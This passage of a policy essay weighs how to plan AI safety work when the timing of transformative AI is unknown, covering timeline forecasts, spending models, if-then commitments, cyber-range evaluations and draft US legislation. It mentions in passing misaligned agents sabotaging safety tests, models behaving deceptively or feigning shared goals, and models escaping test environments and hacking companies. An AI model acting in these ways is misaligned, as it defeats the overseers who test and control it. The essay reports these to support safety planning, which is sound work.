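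Wider use of AI before an intelligence explosion might leave society better prepared. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from Forethought, suggests that wider use could improve government decisions and strengthen defences against biological weapons. It could also spread misinformation and help more people make such weapons, but Forethought expects the benefits to outweigh the harms. These benefits depend on how widely people use AI before the explosion, so a slow capabilities takeoff would not help much if companies kept their best models to themselves.

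The outside world may also change little while the danger grows inside AI companies. In the fast takeoff view that Cotra describes, physical technology barely improves while AI rapidly improves its own software. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although people still make the most consequential decisions. They argue that misaligned agents leading such work could sabotage safety tests, even without an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly but change the outside world slowly therefore has particular reason to work on monitoring inside the companies and on helping governments see what happens there.

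## How should effort be divided when the date is unknown?

A researcher starting a five-year project or a foundation setting a ten-year budget has to commit before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive or how fast takeoff will be. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that both should plan for the whole range of credible dates, not just the one they find most likely.

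### Ord's broad timelines

In his March 2026 essay, Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years from publication, which leaves a 10% chance that such AI arrives by early 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

Ord has two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally informed colleagues who disagree are nearly always wrong. Most of those colleagues are also unsure. Kokotajlo was already famous for short timelines, but the forecast Ord quotes from him gave only a 27% chance that AI would outperform experts by 2028, the single year he considered most likely, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

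Some people who argue publicly about dates may not actually disagree. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right under Ord's distribution.

Expert opinion has changed since March, and Ord's method should take that into account. Someone who trusted Kokotajlo's and Erdil's November forecasts equally would put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at one in three, roughly three times the chance Ord gave transformative AI over a similar period. The forecast would still be broad, because Erdil thinks a much later date is more likely, but it would give much more weight to the early years.

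Ord warns against two ways of misusing a broad forecast. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. If a volcano next to a town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't act as though it won't erupt just because experts consider that outcome credible too. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it will probably last until the events have begun, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. METR's report did change many forecasts before then, which he might not have expected. But on the shortest forecasts, anyone who had waited for it would have started with about a year left.

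Ord recommends hedging, which here means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for them. For example, a funder who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years might put 20% of the budget into work that will be ready by then. Putting in 90% would be a bet on early arrival. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more than they do. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, although he admits it is hard to know what they are all working on.

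If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035, today's leading companies may have collapsed, China may have built its own strong chip industry, and unemployment may have reached double digits. The public may have stopped listening to people who warned of a disaster that did not come. Ord therefore wants some effort to go into ideas that could not succeed now, and less into plans that depend on who runs today's companies and governments.

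### A book that takes five years to matter

A book needs about five years to have a real effect, from the first planning to the time people have read it. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks to humanity, but he gives only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If the book is worthless when AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what he would have calculated without considering timelines.

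The same calculation gives a much worse result on shorter forecasts. In the spring, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance of expert-beating AI during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next. If the 35% is spread evenly over those four years, a book begun in March 2026 had about a 47% chance of being too late. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, and a book begun now would not matter until the end of 2031. Even if the chance did not rise at all in the four years after 2027, the book would keep at most 35–65% of its value. A reasonable guess for the full five years is a 90% chance of being too late.

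| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives first | Value the book keeps | How much better it must be than a project that pays off at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | about 50% | about 50% | 2 times |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | about 90% | about 10% | 10 times |

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for timelines. People's best option is often several times as good as their second best, so it can lose a fifth or even half of its value and still come out ahead. Very few projects are ten times as good as the alternative, so under the November forecast hardly anyone should start such a book.

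The book illustrates Wentworth's rule that a forecast matters when AI may arrive before the work is finished. Ord adds that direct work is more valuable today because safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### Probability and leverage

The calculation for the book includes the probability of each date but not its leverage, meaning how much good the work would do if AI arrived then. Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines argues that people should consider both, but estimates only leverage. A simple way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, but a year of work would do three times as much good if it arrives early. Early arrival then scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and late arrival scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so early arrival deserves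 three-quarters as much weight as late arrival, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

The note compares three scenarios, which differ in when AI fully automates AI research:

| Automated by the end of | What the world is like | Work that benefits most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Much like today, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI. Safety groups are rich but can't spend most of their money in time | Detailed plans that use existing techniques |
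| 2035 | The US probably leads, but China might. People have used AI at today's level for a decade | Outreach to students, and support for junior politicians who may rise to higher office |
| 2045 | The US and China are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had 20 more years to learn | The same slow investments, and a safety research community in China |

It also separates two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If that chance is 80%, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains 1% of the value of a future without takeover. Making that future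 1% better gains only 0.8%, because the improvement is lost if AI takes over.

Takeover impact therefore depends on how good the future would otherwise be, and this may vary with the date. Two researchers, Mia and Will, made separate estimates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in a "near-best" future, and that reaching one requires people to get four things right:

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
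| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Power going to enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding serious failures to reflect or to bargain | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

A single cell in the table can depend on several guesses. For 2027, Mia gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Mia gives China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost everything. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, so the table shows 76%. For 2035, the US chance falls to 55% and the coup risk to 10%, while China's chance rises to 30%, for a total risk of about 20%.

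On these figures, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario according to Mia, and 54% more according to Will. If work aimed at 2035 could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point, work aimed at 2027 would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points to do as much good. This comparison leaves out how likely the scenarios are. For someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the required cut is half as large, between 0.65 and 0.77 points.

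Nearly all of these numbers are personal judgement. Forethought describes several as "illegible guesses" and says that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, Mia and Will might have rated the short timeline highest. The note also contains a small arithmetic error, which doesn't change the ranking of the timelines. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so the future is worth about 75% more in 2035 than in 2045, not 93% more.

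Mia thinks a near-best future is four to five times as likely as Will does, but they roughly agree on how that likelihood varies with the date, because most of their disagreement cancels out when they compare one year with another. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they had discussed the arguments with each other. The method is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because it considers how the chance of a near-best future varies with the date as well as when someone could reduce takeover risk the most.

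Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines, where skilled people will be scarcest. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. People who want to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover should tentatively focus on longer timelines, such as 2045, when a takeover is less likely to undo their work.

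This advice predates the November forecasts. The 2027 scenario now looks much more likely, which favours work aimed at it, but only 13 months remain, which limits how much anyone can still do. The higher likelihood matters more to an engineer who can improve a monitoring system in the spring, while the shortage of time matters more to a funder who would first have to find somebody to hire.

### Reasons to favour early dates

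If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, and each person's work will have mattered more. Owen Cotton-Barratt used this to argue for hedging, assuming that the date is uncertain, that each extra year of work helps less than the one before, and that the field is growing. Suppose safety researchers will have done 5,000 person-years of work if AI arrives in 2028, and 50,000 if it arrives in 2038. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the total, one more person-year does ten times as much good in the 2028 case.

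But the first units of work aren't always the most valuable. A half-finished safety method may protect nobody. If people would be so badly prepared for AI in 2028 that disaster is nearly certain whatever one researcher does, an extra year of work would do more good preparing for a later arrival, when the odds are closer to even. People who are very pessimistic about early arrival may therefore have reason to prepare for later dates, and people who think AI will be dangerous only if it arrives unusually soon have reason to prepare for early ones.

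Early dates are also easier to plan for, because the companies and models will be familiar. Researchers can test a safeguard on a close relative of the system it has to control. But this knowledge goes out of date, and a safeguard that fits one company's current models may be useless in 2035. Knowing a company well also does not help much if it has no time to consider advice.

Urgent work also leaves a team free to switch later. If a team spends 2027 on monitoring and AI has not arrived, it can turn to slower research in 2028, having lost only a year. But a team that starts a six-year training programme and learns next summer that AI is months away will have produced very little. People who do urgent work also learn skills they can use on other problems later.

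This reasoning fails if people repeat it every year. Suppose a group postpones its six-year training programme each January because AI might arrive within two years. If AI arrives in 2038, the group will have trained nobody, even though each of its ten or eleven decisions to postpone was sensible. Forethought makes the more general point that putting off all the work that matters on long timelines has a downside.

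### Reasons to favour late dates

Resources can grow if there is time. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035, and six- to 55-fold by 2045. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate more of their income. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members.

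The higher figures are much less believable than the lower ones, because movements run out of easily persuaded people, lose their sense of purpose or collapse in a scandal. Growth in money also matters less if everyone else's money is growing too, and none of the growth helps if AI arrives before anyone has spent the proceeds.

Some work has to happen in sequence, however many people do it. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and countries can't enforce a treaty before they sign it. This is a good reason to start such work early, but it doesn't show how early. In 2014, Ord was less sure of this consideration than of his others, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead of only a couple of years. AI may now shorten some research steps, though not the political ones.

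Career stage also matters. A student who could do little in 2027 might run a laboratory or a government department by 2040, whereas a senior engineer at a leading company may never again have as much influence as today. The two could share the same forecast and still be right to prepare for different dates. The student's plan depends on experience still being valuable in 2040, which is doubtful if AI has taken over most research by then. Skills in judging, negotiating and managing may hold their value better than skill in running experiments.

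*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) combines several of these effects. Ord compared people's view of the future to nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less clearly they can see it, so they may spend ten years on the wrong problem or solution. This favours doing direct research late, but correcting a field's direction, learning skills, recruiting people and starting anything that needs many steps are worth more when done early.

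Ord assumed, in line with surveys of the time, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. On that assumption, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction had ten times the value it would have later. Because these guesses together make a hundredfold difference, he suggested that people concentrate on growth and direction for the next decade and then move towards research on specific risks.

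That decade ended in 2024. Ord's current median estimate puts transformative AI 12 years away, and researchers can now study systems that have already misbehaved in serious ways. Nearsightedness is therefore a much weaker reason to put off direct work. His older argument still supports some long-term investment, but its timetable now favours research.

### How fast should a funder spend?

Money is easier to save than talent, so the date matters to funders in a different way. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. It works like this:

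1. Each year, the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.
2. Research and influence add up to preparedness, with each extra dollar in a given year buying less than the one before.
3. The chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. More preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.
4. The funder chooses the schedule that gives the best overall chance of success, averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive.

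These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030, depending on the median date of AGI and on how hard it is to make AI safe:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Every figure in the table is above the 3% or less that funders were spending in 2022. If AI is near, a harder problem calls for faster spending, since there may be no later chance. If AI is far away, a harder problem calls for slower spending, so that funders can save enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Hanson's advice to save therefore makes most sense when AI is both distant and hard to make safe.

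A late warning would make savings more valuable. If the funder learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend 10% of its money in that time, the outcome would be 36% better than with no warning. Surprisingly, a funder that expects such a warning should also spend faster beforehand.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. A funder that was nearly certain of a medium timeline would gain 40% if it became convinced of a short one and changed its spending to match. A funder that moved from a short to a medium timeline would gain only 20%. Spending too slowly is therefore the worse mistake in this model, which supports some hedging towards early dates.

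The results depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about returns, growth and competition, and they warn that the model poorly represents research by people the funder doesn't control. This weakness matters more now that AI companies do so much safety research themselves. The table also doesn't cover the newest forecasts, whose medians fall before its first column.

In 2026, the same question divided people who broadly agree that an intelligence explosion may come soon. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for saving most philanthropic money until the explosion is under way. Investments might grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and a foundation could use AI for its projects instead of finding and training staff. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before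 the end of 2029.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks it should be 30–50%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast as money saved now. Suppose someone could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If they wait until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and that donor's share will have fallen from half to about 1%. New organisations also need years to find out what works and earn people's trust. MacAskill himself worries that philanthropy may depend on slow lessons from the real world that no amount of AI labour can speed up, and he thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

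Part of this dispute is about whether to prioritize preventing AI takeover or improving the long-term future if humanity survives. Carol N explains that MacAskill prioritizes the second because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. Money saved for an intelligence explosion could help steer towards the best of those futures. It can't help prevent a takeover that happens before anyone spends it, so a donor who mainly fears takeover should spend much more now.

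AI companies face a similar choice about when to use computing power for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses development for a fixed period for this research. Starting the pause later is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the results of an earlier pause would have lost their value by then. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a company divides its computing power. In that model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, and moving most of it early, achieves nearly all the gains available at the standard budget. Both results favour an early start unless there is a specific reason to wait.

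### A plan for both early and late arrival

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it would not be ready for crucial events in 2027, or if it assumes those events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they happen later.

The test would reject almost everything if it were applied strictly to single projects. Ord's book fails the first half, and an emergency monitoring system might fail the second. Mowshowitz also says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. The test makes more sense when applied to everything that an organisation, or the whole field, is doing, because a slow project can then be the fallback for a fast one.

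An unknown date still rules out many plans. A government can't rely on a treaty that takes effect in 2032 unless it has some measure ready for the years before. A foundation can't put all its money into training students, nor can it save its money for an intelligence explosion if its board takes nine months to approve a grant. But a research group shouldn't spend its last dollar in December 2027, or tell the public that disaster will come that year, because it may still need money and credibility in 2035. A student who leaves university for a one-year project should have a plan for what to do afterward.

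Mowshowitz's own advice on money nearly fails the second half. In a passage quoted in the comments on Carol N's post, he tells donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon to spend their money "as quickly as possible". He adds that they can still hedge, and they would have to, because a donor with nothing left in 2028 has no fallback.

Some investments are worthwhile whether timelines are short or long. Sarma and colleagues recommend evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research, which people can use in early versions and keep improving for years. They caution that many of these preparations may not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. So a foundation choosing between two monitoring projects of similar quality should prefer the one that will have something working by the summer of 2027, even if the other would be slightly better in 2030.

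## Can safety rules be written that need no forecast?

A company or government can tie its safeguards to what AI can do, so that it doesn't have to guess when a danger will arrive. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a specified safeguard once a model shows a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Companies first published such policies in late 2023.

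Karnofsky hoped that such promises would appeal to people who disagree about timelines. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon can also expect the safeguard soon, and those who think the capability is decades away can expect the company to do little more than run tests.

### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has four steps:

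1. The company names the dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. For example, a model might cross it if it gave someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. The company tests its models for this capability.
3. If a model has it, the company may release the model only in a form that reliably refuses to give such advice, even to a determined user. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them.
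4. If the company can't do this yet, it must not release or even store such a model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

The second step is difficult. The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can run that test safely. Researchers could have them work with a harmless substitute instead, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests, such as a set of biology questions, are therefore much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Testers can also miss an ability if they prompt the model badly or give it too few tools.

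Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning the company acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

### What the companies promised

By 2024, three leading companies had detailed policies along these lines. They differed in how firmly they tied particular safeguards to particular capabilities:

| Company | How it graded models in 2024 | What it promised |
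| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | From "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk | To release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower |
| Anthropic | By AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous organisms | To apply stricter security and protection against misuse at each level, and to pause if necessary |
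| Google DeepMind | By "critical capability levels" | To choose safeguards case by case, and to pause or take extra precautions if they were not ready |

OpenAI applied its policy to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before releasing the model. OpenAI now considers a model's hacking ability critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so the company tested its safeguards and security more heavily. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is how a buffer should work.

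Anthropic applies the same idea to AI research with its threshold for dramatic acceleration. An if-then commitment can therefore cover an intelligence explosion as well as weapons, but only if the company notices the acceleration in time to respond.

A company can also technically keep its promise by changing the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments people would have written in 2020. People then might well have called for a pause once AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both, or nearly, and development has continued. The criticism is fair, but people in 2020 may have chosen poor thresholds, and Karnofsky expected many of the tests of 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has learned something or is weakening its commitment if it changes a threshold,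 and explains why, before any of its models gets close.

### Warning time and response time

An if-then commitment doesn't need a date, but it needs enough warning time. Warning time runs from when a test sets off the alarm until a model has the dangerous capability. Response time is how long the company needs to prepare its safeguards. If the warning time is shorter than the response time, the company has to pause for the difference or break its commitment.

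How much warning a buffer gives depends on how fast AI is improving, and people can badly misjudge that speed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete on its own, counted in human working time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months.

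Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete tasks of a certain length, and sets its warning threshold at an eighth of that length. Task length must then double three times before the model is dangerous, which gives the company 24 months of warning if each doubling takes 8 months, but only 14 if each takes 4.7. A safeguard that takes 18 months to prepare would be ready six months early in the first case and four months late in the second.

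The company could set the alarm lower. To get 18 months of warning, it would need to set the alarm at about a fifth of the dangerous length if the doubling time is 8 months, and at about a fourteenth if the doubling time is 4.7 months. So it would still need to forecast how fast that length will grow.

During a fast takeoff, there may be no buffer large enough. If the doubling time fell to one month, 18 months of warning would require an alarm set 18 doublings below the danger, at about 1/260,000 of the dangerous task length. If that length were a year of full-time work, the alarm would go off once AI could do a task that takes a person about half a minute, so every useful model would set it off.

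Late measurement also shortens the warning. A 16-week delay, like the one before METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models, would use up about a quarter of a 14-month warning.

A pause is supposed to make up for any shortfall. In the example with the alarm at an eighth, the company would have to pause for four months at the faster of AISI's two rates, but for 15 months if ability doubled every month. Few companies would wait that long while their rivals carried on. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a company from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it easier for companies to commit, but they are most likely to use it when progress is fast and the pause matters most.

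Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold for long in a race. He wanted regulation to replace them, probably with international coordination. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* discusses a treaty on the same model, which countries would activate when they found red-line capabilities in a leading AI system. One objection on the page is that people would "race to the brink and hope" they can stop. Countries could partly address this by agreeing on a buffer, so that they stop well short of the brink. But the size of that buffer would again depend on how fast they expect AI to improve.

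One company's safeguards don't protect people from everyone else's models. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. It has since found smaller gaps, though it does not know whether open-weight models will match the best models' latest gains as quickly. If they do, a company that blocks a dangerous ability in its own model gives everyone else only a few months to strengthen their defences.

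Companies and governments can also shorten their response time. Google DeepMind's "anytime" safeguards, which it can put in place at short notice, are an attempt to do this.

### What the cyber tests showed in eight months

AISI's tests of hacking ability show how short a real warning can be. In these tests, a model attacks a cyber range, a simulated computer network. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

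In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later finished both.

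By then AISI had started to need harder tests, so it worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to build Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the network in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

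*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts had spent five months building the cyber range, and that the models beat it the first time AISI tested them. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to go unbeaten "for a lot longer".

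The result does not mean that anyone can now use a chatbot to break into a well-defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found improvement outside that range, in tests where models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% and 39%. Neither solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

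Suppose a government had decided in April that hospitals and power companies must strengthen their networks once a model could take over the small test network. The hospitals and companies would have had eight months before AISI announced that models had beaten its hardest range, but only about four before OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its next model. That is enough time for the basic measures AISI recommended in April, such as installing security updates and controlling who has access, but not for a hospital to replace all its old equipment.

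The tests also need lead time. A range that every new model beats can't give further warning, so AISI has to start building the next one months before it knows how good the models will be, and guess how hard to make it. If the new range is too easy, as Zero Energy was, the first result arrives after models have passed the level the range was meant to detect.

AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models critical. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, with safeguards. The release didn't necessarily break OpenAI's 2024 promise, which concerned the risk that remained after safeguards. But public safety now depends on how well the safeguards work, and AISI's test didn't measure that because it ran without them.

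### A law that starts after 18 months

Governments usually respond more slowly than companies. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, describes the act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

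The strongest of three AI safety bills before Congress, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A federal agency could also limit how fast a company's AI improves and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

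Most of these measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. The AI Futures Project estimates that takeoff, from the automated coder to AI that outperforms experts, would take about as long. If the automated coder arrived on the day the bill passed, the evaluators would start work just as takeoff ended. Ege Erdil's forecast implies roughly a 15% chance of an intelligence explosion within 18 months, so on his view they would probably start in time. The bill contains no forecast, but its starting date is reasonable on some forecasts and far too late on others.

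The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. This helps, but somebody has to discover that a model is dangerous before the Secretary can stop it, and the evaluators best placed to discover this would arrive later. Outside auditors might fill part of the gap. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

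Starting the whole law at once might not achieve much, because the government also needs people who can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of another federal testing proposal that a requirement to test models before release has force only once the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for evaluators as soon as a bill passes, before their full legal powers begin.

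In September 2024, Karnofsky guessed that policymakers might be able to base regulations on if-then commitments in about two years. The draft bills appeared only slightly later than that. But if the SAFE AI Act passed at the start of 2027, most of its requirements would take effect nearly four years after his essay. He had warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

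In a later essay, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore favoured putting early versions of safety measures into use and improving them afterwards, as AI companies do with their products. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act are a step towards this approach, since a crude power that exists in 2027 may be more useful than a refined one that starts in 2028.

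### Policies that help on any timeline

Some policies are useful even without a trigger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed four in his newsletter Import AI, in an essay that people have often reposted. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, calls them "no regret" actions, because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- building up organisations outside the AI companies that can measure and test AI
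- helping governments to monitor how AI changes the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- making leading AI companies more secure

Clark contrasted these with actions that people would probably regret if AI took longer than they expected. His examples were making security at AI companies so strict that working there became miserable, and requiring outside testing of every model before release, which he called extremely costly. The testing measure he had favored would create the ability to test models without forcing companies to use it.

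Clark's employer would have to pay for mandatory tests and accept the delays, which is a reason to treat his list with some caution. But he did not use it to argue against doing more. He was increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and said his four actions would "almost certainly not!" be enough in that case. A policy can be a good idea on every timeline and still be far from enough on the shortest one.

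The boundary between the two lists has also moved. Clark put mandatory testing among the actions people might regret. Less than two years later, all three bills before Congress would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI. Regretting such a rule now looks less likely because forecasts have shortened and real break-ins have occurred.

Transparency is not on Clark's list, but it has similar advantages. A company that already has a safety policy can publish it at little extra cost, and outsiders can then check whether the company follows it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to adopt and publish such policies, even though the US government has opposed state efforts to regulate leading AI models.

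Transparency is limited if companies decide what to reveal. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' voluntary agreements but said these cover only what the companies allow. They asked Congress for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards. Such audits can work under any forecast, provided there are auditors to do them.

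### Should a strong plan ignore new forecasts?

Holly Elmore argued in 2025 that a plan that changes with every small forecast update is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on developing more advanced AI. She thought the risk of catastrophe had been too high for at least two years, so the exact date no longer mattered much to what people should do.

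She had watched people drop promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029. They then spent months looking for something faster and often found something worse. In her view, they were treating the median date as a deadline after which nothing would count. But a project can do a lot of good before its benefits peak, and half the probability lies after the median.

One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single year, but thought narrower forecasts would still help with important decisions. The commenter pointed out that most people who might make those decisions, including many in government, did not expect very powerful AI within the decade, and that evidence-based forecasts had already persuaded some of them to pay attention. Elmore replied that forecasts also cause panic and invite people to quibble over details. The commenter answered that a specific forecast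 can help people who have a vague sense that disaster is inevitable and feel powerless.

Elmore is right about small updates. If a forecaster moves the median from September 2029 to June 2029, a campaign for safety testing should carry on as before. But the changes of late 2026 were much larger, large enough to change which demands a campaign should put first, even if its goal stays the same. Someone who now sees an even chance of AI that outperforms experts by the end of 2027 can still want the SAFE AI Act, but has good reason to push hardest for the parts that take effect immediately.

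A pause also depends partly on timing. Elmore's proposal is unusually robust because it does not depend on how capable the latest model is. But campaigners need time to win public support, and countries need time to agree on how they would check one another. If those steps take five years, their value depends on the forecast, as with any other five-year project.

The recent record somewhat favours Elmore on persuading officials. When Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act, she talked about models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, and her co-sponsor Don Beyer mentioned recent incidents and warnings from experts. Neither gave a date. The letter to the Senate also relied on incidents and whistleblowers. Forecasts may have influenced the experts who gave the warnings, but lawmakers seem to find it easier to act on something that has already happened.

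### What early rules cost if the danger is distant

If dangerous AI is decades away, an if-then commitment costs much less than a rule that applies its strictest safeguards to every model from the start, because the company mostly pays for tests until a model meets the condition for stricter safeguards.

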